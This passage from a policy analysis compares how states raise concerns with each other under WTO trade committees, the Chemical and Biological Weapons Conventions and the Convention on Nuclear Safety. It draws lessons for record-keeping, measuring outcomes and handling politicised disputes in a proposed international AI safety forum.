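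The right comparison is still with what would have happened if no government had raised the concern, and no resolution rate includes it. Spain may have withdrawn its labelling decree because other governments objected or because Spanish retailers disliked it, but the concern counts as resolved and raises the rate in both cases.

### A record for an AI forum

An AI forum could start with better records than the WTO's, because it would have no backlog from 1995 to reconstruct. For each concern, the secretariat should record the promise, its due date and exactly what the raising state asked for. It should also record when the raising state first wrote to the answering state, when the reply came, and when the conduct changed. The figures would then include cases where a state acts after a private letter and the concern drops off the agenda before the meeting.

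"Resolved" is too broad a label for AI. Corvania might have nothing more to ask whether Estmere had published its findings, shown that there was no lapse or simply outlasted the model, but only publication would correct a lapse. The record could use six outcomes:

- fixed: the state or company has done what it promised
- partly fixed: it has done some of it
- explained: the raising state accepts that there was no lapse
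- overtaken: the developer has withdrawn the model, or the company has rewritten the promise
- no information: nobody has raised the concern for two years, and the raising state has not reported an outcome
- open: the raising state is still waiting

Without the "overtaken" label, a country could most easily improve its score by rewriting a promise. For the same reason, the secretariat should never move a concern from "no information" to "fixed" unless someone reports that it has been fixed. Once a year, it should ask every state that raised a concern whether the concern has been fixed, and publish the number of replies next to the rate.

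In trade, it makes sense to accept the raising state's word that a concern is settled, because its exporters soon find out whether a barrier has gone. That word would be less reliable in AI. If France told Canada that a developer had tested its shutdown mechanism, Canada might accept this out of politeness or because it could not check. It might also drop the matter in exchange for help with something else. The record should therefore show separately what each state says and what the secretariat could confirm from public sources. If the promise was to publish a document, the secretariat can check by looking for it. If the act took place inside a company, the entry might have to read "fixed, according to both states; not confirmed". That is unsatisfying, but it would let readers give the claim less weight.

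The secretariat should also record, on the day a state raises a concern, how serious it is. Trade researchers can later use lost sales as a rough measure of seriousness, but an AI forum would have no such figure. If governments graded concerns only after they knew the outcome, they would be tempted to call the unsettled ones minor. A crude scale would be enough, perhaps one that separates late paperwork from missing safeguards. Without one, a forum could report a high settlement rate for years by getting governments to post overdue documents, while every concern about dangerous models stayed open.

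Suppose that an invented forum has heard 40 concerns in its first four years. Eight are fixed, four partly fixed, six explained and three overtaken. On nine there is no information, and ten are still open. The forum could publish any of these rates without telling a lie:

| What counts as settled | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (8) | All 40 | 20% |
| Fixed or partly fixed (12) | All 40 | 30% |
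| Fixed, partly fixed or explained (18) | All 40 | 45% |
| Everything no longer open (30) | All 40 | 75% |
| Fixed, partly fixed or explained (18) | The 21 that ended with a known outcome | 86% |

The 75% comes from treating silence as success, and the 86% from leaving out every case that is awkward or unfinished. The fairest single figure is probably 35%, which counts the twelve concerns that are at least partly fixed out of 34. It excludes the six explained concerns because there was nothing to correct. A newer forum would score lower even if it worked equally well, since its concerns would have had less time to be fixed. A better measure would be the share of each year's concerns that governments had fixed within, say, six months.

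Even the 35% figure is not enough to tell whether the questions made any difference. The secretariat's list of overdue promises could help, because it would include lapses that no state had raised. Suppose there were 20 of these, and governments at least partly fixed seven over the same period. That is also 35%, so the forum would have no evidence that its questions had helped. They might still have helped if states had chosen to raise cases that were harder to fix. To find out, the secretariat could randomly choose which overdue items the committee took up first, and compare those with the items still waiting. Governments might accept random selection for missing documents, but probably not for lapses they thought dangerous.

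## Trade concerns that were not settled, or were settled at a cost

To explain why some concerns stay open, Holzer studied the 15 TBT concerns that became formal disputes between 1995 and 2017. She found four main causes: strong public support for the measure in the answering state, political conflict between the two states, half-hearted use of the talks, and thorough talks that still ended in disagreement. Recognising these early helps, because a forum can respond differently to each. But Holzer worked from a few cases whose outcome she already knew, and she didn't count how often the same conditions occurred in the hundreds of concerns that never became disputes.

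Raising a concern can also fail without leading to a dispute. Governments have repeated some complaints for many years without going to court, and they have ended others by weakening or delaying a rule that protected people.

### Measures that a government won't give up

TBT members discussed France's ban on asbestos in June 1997, and Canada started a dispute the following year. Holzer sees no chance that France would have accepted a milder rule, because the dangers of asbestos were so widely known by then. The talks about seal products took longer to fail. Members first questioned national bans in Belgium and the Netherlands, and Canada began a case in 2007. The complainants still hoped for a withdrawal, but the EU extended the ban to all its member states, and Canada and Norway each began a case in 2009. European rules on genetically modified food also expanded, from labelling and tracing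 to a moratorium on new approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina all began cases over the moratorium in 2003.

The talks about American rules on clove cigarettes failed, but they took little time, because Indonesia learned within two meetings that it had little to gain from a third. In November 2009 the US delegate told the committee that his government would not reverse its ban, because the Obama administration gave high priority to protecting Americans' health, especially that of young people. Indonesia started a dispute in 2010.

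Public support can't be the whole explanation. Holzer also thinks a genuine health purpose can make the committee a better place than a court to settle a concern, because the two sides can bargain over changes without arguing about the law. Chile's food label and the EU's chemicals rules both had such a purpose, and neither led to a dispute. The type of measure may explain the difference. A government can change a label's wording, size or starting date and still have a label, but it can't soften a ban very far before it stops being a ban. If so, a concern is most likely to be settled when the state answering it can change the measure without giving it up.

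In AI, the equivalent would be a government that has promised its voters or its industry not to slow developers down. It might publish an overdue document on request, but it wouldn't introduce mandatory testing because a committee asked. The early sign is a reply like the American one of 2009, in which a delegate immediately says what will not change and cites the head of government's priorities. The state that raised the concern can then ask for something that requires no policy change, such as the criteria officials used when they decided not to act.

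### Conflict between the two states

Russia first banned confectionery from a single Ukrainian producer. As relations between the governments worsened, it extended the bans to other industries, including juice, beer and wallpaper. Ukraine raised five concerns about the bans and started a dispute over them in 2017, two years after starting one over railway equipment. Holzer concludes that the committee could not have found a solution in this situation. In the June 2016 exchange, the Russian delegate had blamed missing Ukrainian documents. That may have been true in some cases, but it is unlikely to explain why the bans spread to several unrelated industries just as relations worsened.

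Hostile governments can still settle some matters. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) studies 47 TBT concerns about digital products, many involving the United States and China. At one recent meeting, the United States repeated its long-standing complaints about China's cybersecurity rules without result. It also thanked China for clarifying a different rule on information technology, but said some of its concerns remained.

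A Chinese question about an American developer, or an American question about a Chinese one, would face the same difficulty. Some of these questions will be sincere, so the committee needs a way to tell when the wider conflict is driving them. In the Ukrainian case, the sign was that the dispute spread from one producer to unrelated goods. In an AI forum, it might be a batch of new concerns about one country soon after that country imposed sanctions or export controls. During such a period, a state raising a concern will probably make the most progress with a narrow request for information.

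### Talks barely used, and talks exhausted

Members discussed the American "dolphin-safe" label for tuna around 2000, in what Holzer calls an inert and superficial way. They did not discuss it again for eight years, although the label was becoming more important to Mexico. In 2008 Mexico started a dispute, which Holzer believes the United States missed a chance to avoid. Nobody can know whether talks in those years would have changed the label, so the case is better evidence that members neglected the concern than that they could have settled it.

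An AI forum could neglect a concern much more quickly than a trade forum. Suppose a small delegation asks about a model's missing safety report, gets a vague reply and doesn't raise the subject again because its one AI specialist has changed jobs. A year later, hospitals in a dozen countries are using the model. This neglect is easy to spot because the concern has left the agenda and the record contains neither a written answer nor a date for one. Automatically returning unanswered concerns to the agenda would prevent most such neglect.

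By contrast, members discussed American country-of-origin labels intensively for seven years without reaching agreement. Canada and Mexico began disputes in 2008, and nearly every point that members had raised in committee reappeared in those two complaints, so the governments had evidently understood each other well enough.

Holzer puts Indonesia's restrictions on beef in the same category. Brazil, a leading exporter of halal meat, accepted the international halal standard but claimed that Indonesia discriminated between countries of origin. It began a dispute over beef in 2016, when it was already in one with Indonesia over chicken. WTO members had been complaining about Indonesia's halal requirements for more than a decade when the WTO reported progress on the country's halal law in November 2026, which suggests that exhausted talks can revive. However, the law is separate from the beef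 rules, and Brazil was not among the governments reporting progress.

Calling a disagreement "insurmountable" explains little beyond the fact that the talks failed. Separating these cases from neglected ones is still useful, because more discussion might help with a neglected concern but probably not with one that has already been discussed at length. For example, two governments might agree on every fact about a developer's tests for biological weapons knowledge but disagree about whether the tests are good enough. Their statements would get longer and more technical with each meeting, while the request and the refusal stayed the same. They would then need a common standard for such tests, or someone outside both governments to judge them, more than another exchange.

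### Concerns that never end

In 2018 Holzer listed 26 TBT concerns that members had discussed for more than five years without a dispute, including five discussed for more than ten. More members raised the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, than any other measure. Thirty-four did so, at 37 meetings between 2003 and 2017. The discussions influenced the regulation's design between 2004 and 2006, while the EU was drafting it. After it took effect in 2007, the EU adopted further measures to help small companies comply and gave developing countries technical advice. Members dropped the subject between 2014 and 2016, then took it up again when the EU amended the regulation and exporters noticed new effects. The last discussion Holzer records was in spring 2017, but she warns against treating that as the end.

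The longest uninterrupted argument was about India's certification scheme for tyres. India refused to recognise international certificates on the grounds that its roads and temperatures were unusual, and it calculated licence fees differently for foreign manufacturers. Other members complained at 33 meetings from 2006 onwards. India modified the scheme several times and repeatedly postponed it, which both sides credited to the private talks before each meeting. Twelve years after the first complaint, the other governments were still asking for more changes.

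Import restrictions over mad cow disease have lasted even longer. Members raised them in the SPS Committee 53 times between June 2004 and March 2025, when they were the longest-running issue on the agenda, according to Food Safety News. The concern covers many countries' restrictions, so the complainants can settle with one government after another and still have reason to raise it again.

How often members raise a concern is therefore a poor guide to whether it succeeds. Lachmann found that members raised a concern about China's cybersecurity measures at 37 meetings between 2011 and 2023, the same number as for REACH. Lachmann saw no sign in the group of concerns that included this one that China was willing to adapt its rules, whereas the EU and India both changed theirs while members were raising concerns about them.

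Even in the better cases, it is hard to say how much the committee contributed. The EU had its own reasons to adjust REACH, since European companies had to comply with it too. Lachmann cites research on another prominent EU law that members had questioned at the WTO. The research found that trade concerns led mainly to changes on secondary and technical points, and that the EU's internal process mattered most.

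Governments have reasons to repeat a concern even when they expect no concession. Lachmann suggests that they want to hold the other state to account without paying for a dispute, or to show companies at home that they are doing something. They may also fear that silence would look like acceptance. Repeating a concern is sensible for each government, but together the repeats fill the agenda. In the SPS Committee in November 2026, 73 of the 78 concerns, or 94%, were repeats, according to the WTO. A year earlier it was 60 out of 71, or 85%, based on figures in Whitworth (2025). The increase is not necessarily a trend, because the share had been 90% in March 2025. In the Goods Council in November 2026, the WTO counted five new concerns among 38, so 87% were repeats.

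A high share of repeated concerns is partly to be expected in a committee that works, because difficult concerns stay on the agenda after easy ones are settled. But the repeats leave less time and attention for new concerns. If an AI forum heard concerns about five new lapses and 73 old ones, several of the old ones might involve models that nobody used any more.

Company safety frameworks are the AI commitments most likely to produce endless concerns, since a company can revise its framework every year and give other governments something new to object to. To judge whether such a concern is still worth discussing, the chair could compare the raising state's latest request with its previous one. If the state now asks for less, or for something different, the talks are probably making progress. In June 2018, delegates discussing three concerns about Chinese cybersecurity rules did little more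 than refer to their statements at the previous meeting. A forum could handle an exchange like that with one line in the minutes, which would keep the concern open and leave more time for others.

### When pressure weakens a protective rule

This section has so far counted a concern as a failure when the complaining governments didn't get what they wanted, but for the people a rule protects, the failure may be that those governments succeeded.

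Holzer counts Chile's food label among the concerns that members managed without a dispute. Chile kept the label, but changed its design and gave producers several years to comply. If the labels work at all, the delay harmed health, because people bought the same food without the warnings during those years. The effect of the redesign is harder to judge, because Holzer doesn't say whether the final label was clearer or weaker than the first, and she studied the trade talks, not Chilean diets.

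How the pressure reached Chile matters for any similar forum. Large food producers could press Chilean regulators directly, and a dozen foreign governments also conveyed their concerns. Chilean consumers had only their own government to speak for them in Geneva. Peru came under similar pressure. Members began to question its measure on healthy eating in 2013 and were still doing so when Holzer wrote.

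Public-health researchers call it "regulatory chill" when a government delays, weakens or abandons a rule because it fears a trade complaint. This is hard to measure because if a ministry drops a plan before notifying the WTO, the WTO has no record of it.

Tobacco provides some evidence on both sides. By 2017 Zimbabwe had raised ten concerns about other countries' tobacco controls and Zambia five, many for countries that seldom use the committee. Between 2011 and 2014, 24 countries joined the discussion of Australia's plan for plain cigarette packets. The Dominican Republic, Honduras, Ukraine and several other tobacco producers criticised the plan. But the EU, Uruguay, New Zealand, Norway, Canada and Brazil spoke in favour and said they intended to adopt similar measures, and the World Health Organization also backed Australia. Governments rarely speak in defence of a state that is answering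 a concern. Ireland, Britain and France later proposed plain packaging too, so the complaints did not deter every government. Holzer thinks the support expressed in committee could hardly have gone unnoticed in the legal cases that followed.

Support of this kind depends on what each government exports. WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists twelve governments that raised or supported a concern that June about Ireland's draft rules under its alcohol law. They included Chile, seven years after the talks about its own food label, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which had all supported plain packaging for tobacco. All four export wine or spirits. Members also objected when Turkey planned to print "alcohol is not your friend" on drinks, and suggested that the message might breach intellectual property rules.

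The usual reply to the health critics is that each WTO member keeps the right to choose its own level of protection. Nobody in the committee can order a government to withdraw a label, and the American refusal over clove cigarettes shows that a determined government can say no. This answers part of the criticism. But the right covers how much protection a government wants, not how it provides it, so Chile's critics could accept the fight against obesity and still attack the label. The right also protects some governments more than others. The United States can ignore a threat of legal action, but a small health ministry with two lawyers may prefer to add three years to the timetable.

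The same kind of argument continues over pesticides. *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that at the SPS meeting in November 2026, the United States and several other countries objected to EU proposals to end import tolerances, residue limits set specifically for imported food. If the EU gives way, the WTO may eventually count the concern as resolved, regardless of what European consumers think of the result.

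An AI forum would run into this problem when a country without a large developer introduced mandatory safety tests. If it required three months of outside testing before a foreign company could sell a model there, the company's home government might complain about the delay and ask for a shorter period. The smaller country might agree in order to keep access to the model. The sign of this problem is a government raising a concern to ask for a later date, a higher threshold or a lighter penalty, based mainly on what the rule would cost a company.

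A fairly simple defence would be for the forum to admit only concerns that a state or company is doing less than it promised, and leave complaints about excessive strictness to the trade committees, which already hear them. Some complaints about strictness would still get in as claims of a broken promise. A government could argue, for example, that a strict national test broke a promise to use common evaluation methods. The chair would have to ask whether granting the request would leave the public better or worse protected, and governments would sometimes disagree about that.

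### AI and cybersecurity rules as trade barriers

Governments have already used trade committees to question AI rules. In March 2022 China raised a concern about the EU's proposed AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier AI systems. China initially made eight points, including requests that the EU narrow its definition of an AI system and drop a requirement to give authorities access to a system's source code. The EU replied that its definition was in line with the OECD's, and that officials would have to give reasons before seeing any code. At later meetings, China also questioned the testing procedures and the size of the penalties.

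China eventually stopped asking for a narrower definition, although the EU had not granted one. Lachmann notes that the final law's definition is still broad, and describes the EU as willing to explain its proposal but not to take advice on it. From China's perspective, the talks failed. A European official responsible for AI safety would probably say that the committee had worked as it should, because the EU had to give its reasons in public and kept the rule. The EU also had advantages that Chile lacked, including a market that few developers could afford to leave.

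Some of the objections raise real questions about how trade law applies to AI. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고, 2026), by a South Korean trade official, points out that the TBT Agreement's drafters had physical goods with fixed characteristics in mind. An AI system can change after it has passed its test, and is partly a product and partly a service. An approval procedure that makes sense for a tyre may have to be repeated for an AI model, and a foreign developer could reasonably ask how often.

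Cybersecurity rules have caused more friction. In June 2023 China raised a concern about EU security requirements for products with digital elements, and the WTO lists no other government in support. In May 2026 China complained about a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Feng, 2026, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*). According to a Third World Network report on a meeting of the WTO's services council in 2026, China objected that the EU wanted to judge suppliers in 18 sectors by "non-technical risks". China said this would arbitrarily shut companies from certain countries out of the European market.

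The EU could answer that some risks are non-technical. A laboratory can test a router for faults but can't tell whether a foreign government might order the manufacturer to misuse it. But a rule based on a company's nationality gives the company nothing to fix, which makes the concern almost impossible to settle. A safety concern about an AI model would be just as hard to settle if the real objection was to the country the model came from. An early sign of this would be that the state raising the concern could not name any test result or document that would satisfy it.

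If an AI forum existed alongside the trade committees, the same government could face opposite complaints in the two bodies. China has asked in the TBT Committee why European officials need to see source code. In an AI forum, another state might ask whether those officials see enough of it to check a developer's claims. A reluctant government could use either complaint as an excuse, for example by telling the AI forum that trade rules prevented it from demanding more. The two secretariats could make this harder by exchanging their lists of concerns, so that delegates would at least know what the government had said in the other body.

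### How technical talks become political

All but one of the 47 digital concerns that Lachmann collected up to the summer of 2025 involved China, the EU or the United States. China had to answer 19 of them. The EU had to answer 16, of which China had raised 14. The United States raised or helped to raise 25 and had to answer only three. Smaller developing countries hardly took part. Lachmann connects the low number of concerns about the United States to its preference for leaving matters to the market, since a government with fewer rules gives others less to question. Having few rules would protect a country less in an AI safety forum, where others could raise a concern about the lack of rules.

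Before 2015 most concerns were about transparency, such as a missing notification. Since then, more governments have objected to the substance of a rule, and in a few cases have asked for the whole measure to be dropped. China's Cybersecurity Law and Encryption Law had come up 26 and 27 times by November 2025, after eight years of discussion. By then the WTO had marked 25 TBT concerns on all subjects as resolved or partially resolved, and none of them was on Lachmann's list.

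None of the digital concerns had become a formal dispute either, but Lachmann argues that many share the features of the concerns that did end in court. The two states are already at odds, the answering state regards the rule as a flagship policy, and the discussion becomes inert as a result. Three of Holzer's causes thus tend to occur together in digital matters. Judging the committee only by the disputes it prevented would miss these problems and make its handling of digital concerns look like a complete success. A chair who noticed only the dull statements might prescribe more discussion, even though the other two problems had caused the dullness.

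Lachmann's evidence comes from a small number of concerns and from official minutes, which leave out what delegates said to each other in private. The pattern also has exceptions. The United States and China have objected to the same European measure and to the same two Indian ones. Several governments thanked Viet Nam for constructive replies about its cybersecurity rules. They stopped raising those rules in the TBT Committee in November 2023, but the subject was still on the services council's agenda in 2025.

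Concerns can also move between agenda items within a single committee. The EU raised China's Data Security Law once as a separate concern, then continued its complaints under the heading of the Cybersecurity Law, so anyone counting agenda items would have seen one concern disappear. An AI forum's secretariat could prevent this misreading by linking related concerns in its records, for example when a question about one model continues as a question about its successor.

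Leading AI developers are in much the same position as the rules Lachmann studied, because governments see them as a source of national power. A question about a country's best-known AI company might reach the prime minister the same day, which rarely happens with a dispute about a mango certificate. The earliest sign that a technical concern is becoming political may be a change in who answers it, such as when the AI institute's experts stop attending and a diplomat reads a statement about national sovereignty. The committee has then probably lost its chance of a technical answer for now.

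Another sign is an argument about whether the committee may discuss the subject at all. Russia denied that a law requiring manufacturers to pre-install Russian software was a technical regulation. China said that questions about storing data and sending it abroad went beyond the TBT Agreement. India claimed that its telecommunications rules were exempt because they served national security, but the United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of the rules it covers. Answering states have made such objections less often in recent years, and the EU did not use one to avoid China's questions about the AI Act. In an AI forum, national security would be the most tempting of these objections, since a state could apply it to almost any powerful model. The forum's founding text could follow the TBT Agreement by letting states cite security in their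 answers but not as grounds for refusing to answer.

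## What happened when states questioned each other about weapons and nuclear safety

Governments also question each other about chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear power plants. In some ways these exchanges are a better guide for an AI forum than exchanges about trade, because the facts are often secret or too dangerous to publish, and a government may treat a question as an attack on its security. But states have made only a few formal accusations about weapons, so it is easy to read too much into any one of them.

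### The questions about Navalny

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors and an Executive Council of 41 states. Under Article IX, any member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification. The member asked must reply within 10 days, with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how the information resolves it. This rule is stricter than any the trade committees have.

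A state dissatisfied with the reply can put its question through the Executive Council, which may ask for a group of experts to examine the evidence. The state can also demand an inspection of any site in the other country. The Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request.

Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight in Russia on 20 August 2020. After emergency treatment in Omsk, he went to a hospital in Berlin, where German experts found that someone had poisoned him with a Novichok nerve agent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took its own samples, and its laboratory and two others, in France and Sweden, confirmed the finding, according to *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021). Russia asked the OPCW about a visit that October, but they could not agree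 on terms.

In October 2021, 45 states put four questions to Russia under Article IX, including what it had done to investigate and why it could not accept the OPCW's standard terms for a visit. Russia replied two days later with a 235-page document, which Meier and Kelle (2021) describe as a tit-for-tat response. The document consisted largely of old correspondence, news articles and questions from a far-right party in the German parliament. Russia also put its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which replied on 18 October.

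All the replies arrived on time, but neither side accepted the other's. In *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom*, the UK delegation to the OPCW (2021) said that Russia had made no attempt to answer the four questions. In *Request for Circulation of a Document*, Russia's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2021) called the Western replies "bereft of substance". The Western complaint was stronger, because several laboratories had confirmed the Western account and Russia controlled the places where the poisoning must have happened.

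One Russian complaint is still relevant to AI. Russia objected that the OPCW had removed the chemical's formula from its published report at Germany's insistence. When Russia asked for the formula, Sweden referred it to Germany, and Germany referred it to the OPCW. There are good reasons not to publish the formula for a new nerve agent, but the omission let Russia talk about that instead of its own failure to investigate. A government whose best evidence of a flaw in an AI model was too dangerous to publish would have the same difficulty. Showing the evidence in confidence to a trusted body might persuade other governments, but Russia rejected the OPCW's findings even though the OPCW knew the formula.

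The 45 states did not demand an inspection. No state had used that procedure by early 2026, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. At the members' annual conference in November 2021, 55 states joined a statement about the poisoning, and no further action followed for several years.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026). Russia rejected the "absurd insinuations" but said it was always ready for a fact-based expert discussion, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). This time the five governments sent their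 questions through the Executive Council on 5 March 2026. Russia again met the deadline, responding on 13 March, and France followed up with a letter on 4 May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy representative said that Russia's delegation had blamed Western secret services for the poisoning. An inspection might not have settled the matter. Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist, told Meduza that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the epibatidine and that staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. Inspectors at an AI company would face a similar problem if its staff had deleted the records of a test.

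Russia has faced some consequences, though it is hard to connect them to the questions. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven people and two institutes over the poisons used against Navalny and Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, according to ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons used on Navalny* (2026). Russia has also lost four elections in a row for a seat on the Executive Council. In 2023 it missed by one vote, with 65, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. In November 2026 it received only 46, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). The invasion of Ukraine probably contributed more to those defeats than anything Russia wrote about Navalny.

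### Missing paperwork under the same treaty

The OPCW has handled routine problems much better. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the members' first declarations about their chemical weapons and industry were still missing. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that many governments had underestimated the work involved. The United States was late too, because it had not yet passed the necessary law. The OPCW avoided calling these states non-compliant. Its staff instead sent reminders, helped governments with their declarations and in some cases went to collect them.

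Progress was slow. In 2003 the members gave themselves two years to pass the laws the treaty required and set up the offices to apply them, but ten years later 97 states still had not finished. Trapp finds, however, that the quality of national laws and administration improved measurably over time. The members also dealt pragmatically with the two largest owners of chemical weapons, the United States and Russia, when both missed the final deadline for destroying their stocks. Trapp worked at the OPCW for 13 years and may be inclined to think well of its methods, but openly acknowledges that they failed after chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of Skripal divided the members.

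The comparison is helpful because the treaty and most of the states were the same. A government that had forgotten to send a declaration lost little by sending it, and everyone could see when it arrived. Russia, however, would have lost a great deal by admitting that its officials had poisoned Navalny. More tactful wording might have made the exchange politer, but it would hardly have changed what Russia stood to lose.

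### Two accusations about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors and no counterpart to the OPCW. Article V requires members to consult each other and cooperate to solve any problems with the treaty. At later conferences, members added a procedure for formal meetings, but they have held only two. According to CBRNe World's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), they have repeatedly agreed that a state accused of a breach should give a "specific and timely response". However, they have set no deadline like the ten-day one for chemical weapons.

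Cuba requested the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997. It alleged that an American government aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, while flying over the province of Matanzas in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to show a Cuban airliner where the plane was. Ian Soutar, a British diplomat, chaired a meeting of members in Geneva in August 1997, and several governments then sent written comments. In December, Soutar reported that the members could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed. The insect had already spread to other Caribbean islands, so it could also have reached Cuba on its own.

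Russia asked for the second meeting in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that the United States was funding biological weapons laboratories there, citing documents that it said came from captured Ukrainian laboratories. It had already made these claims three times in the UN Security Council, according to *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* (Quinn, 2022). According to a US State Department statement, *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022), delegations from 89 countries attended the meeting that September, and the United States and Ukraine gave detailed presentations about their public health work.

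On 9 September, members adopted a report stating that they had reached no consensus on the outcome. Russia, Ukraine and the United States all had to agree to the wording, so it could hardly have stated anything else. But *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that eight other states gave Russia limited support, while more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate. The council rejected the proposal, Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon allegations*, but Russia kept repeating the claims in 2023.

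A verification body might have helped more in the Cuban case than in the Ukrainian one. If inspectors had reached Matanzas within weeks of the flight, they could have collected insects, looked for signs of how long they had been there, and compared them with those on nearby islands. By the following August, delegates had little evidence beyond each other's papers. In Ukraine, inspectors could have visited the laboratories and reported what they found, which would have helped undecided governments. But Russia probably would not have accepted the report, given its response to the OPCW's findings about Navalny. The lack of inspectors helps explain why both meetings ended without findings, but it doesn't fully explain why the governments still disagreed.

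The two cases also show how a state can misuse a right to ask questions. Russia drew a week of international attention to a claim it could not support. A government could use the same tactic in an AI forum by presenting forged test results for a rival's model. The rival would then have to either stay silent or reveal how it really tests the model. The American and Ukrainian presentations suggest that a detailed answer can persuade most of the audience, if the state can safely disclose that much.

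The largest known breach of the treaty, a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, came to light through defectors rather than consultation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements that looks for lessons for AI, describes this case and notes that the United States rejected a proposed verification system because it might expose companies' secrets. AI developers would make the same objection, which is another reason to value the whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris.

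### Routine questions about nuclear power plants

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, states question each other even when no one suspects a breach. The convention took effect in 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Roughly every three years, each party writes a national report on how it is meeting its duties, from the independence of its regulator to its emergency plans. The other parties send written questions about the report, and the state answers in writing before they all meet. Across all the reports, these questions number in the thousands.

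At the review meeting, the parties divide into groups of countries. Each state presents its report, takes further questions, and receives a list of challenges to cover in its next report. The questioned state therefore has to return to the subject itself, whereas in trade the state that raised an unresolved concern has to remember to put it back on the agenda. A question from an ally attracts little notice, because every state has to answer some.

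The convention makes the company that holds a plant's licence primarily responsible for safety, and obliges the state to ensure that the company meets that responsibility. Delegates can therefore question a government about how it supervises the company, as they could under the Paris clause on national safety standards.

The reviews have changed what governments report. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to strengthen safety requirements, including for existing plants. The United States opposed it, and in February 2015 the parties instead adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration, under which states should regularly reassess existing plants and make reasonable improvements. The parties also agreed to cover the declaration's principles in their national reports, so governments could question each other about them even though no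 court could enforce them. The Paris signatories could likewise report on their own declaration and question each other about it without turning it into a treaty.

It is much harder to show that the questions have made plants safer. Many countries added backup power and flood protection after Fukushima, but the accident itself, their own regulators and their voters all gave them strong reasons to. Japan's experience before the accident is discouraging. The convention requires countries to effectively separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. Japan took part in four review meetings while a single ministry was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating the plants. It set up an independent regulator only in 2012, after the disaster.

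Outsiders can't easily tell how hard other governments pressed Japan, because discussions in review meetings are confidential. The convention gives the parties no inspectors and sets no penalty for a poor report. At most meetings a few states, mainly ones without nuclear power plants, have sent no report or stayed away. Iran ran a nuclear plant at Bushehr for more than a decade without joining the convention. The schedule is also easily disrupted. The parties merged the meeting due in 2020 with the next one because of the pandemic, so six years passed between the 2017 review and the one in March 2023.

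The war in Ukraine revealed a deeper limit of peer questioning, which could do little about a plant that the responsible state no longer controlled. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukraine was still responsible for the plant's safety under the convention, but its regulator could no longer inspect it. Other states could ask Ukraine about the plant at the 2023 meeting, but Ukraine could not fix the problems there. Russia and Ukraine also blamed each other for shelling the site. Questions about the plant had become accusations between enemies, which a procedure designed for engineers and regulators could do little to resolve. The most useful independent information came from staff whom the International Atomic Energy Agency had stationed at the plant since September 2022 under a separate arrangement.

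### What the cases have in common

The table compares these cases on four points and adds START I, a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons.

| Case | Could anyone check the facts? | Was an answer owed? | Technical matter or accusation of bad faith? | Were the parties rivals? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: missing declarations | Yes, by seeing what had arrived | Yes, the declaration itself | Technical | Mostly not | Slow improvement |
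| Chemical weapons: Navalny | The poison, yes; who used it, hardly | Yes, within 10 days | Accusation | Yes | No agreement |
| Biological weapons: Cuba, 1997 | Too late for most of them | Yes, but with no deadline | Accusation | Yes | No conclusion |
| Biological weapons: Ukraine, 2022 | No inspectors to do so | Yes, but with no deadline | Accusation | Yes | No consensus |
| Nuclear safety: routine reviews | In part, from national reports | Yes, a regular report | Technical | Mostly not | Better reporting; effect on safety unclear |
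| START I: disputes over compliance | Yes, by inspection | A joint commission had to deal with it | Mostly technical | Yes | Settled |

The duty to answer seems to have made the least difference to the outcome. Russia twice met a strict deadline without resolving anything, while the United States and Ukraine gave long presentations under a rule with no deadline. A deadline is still worth having in an AI forum, but it can't be relied on to get truthful answers.

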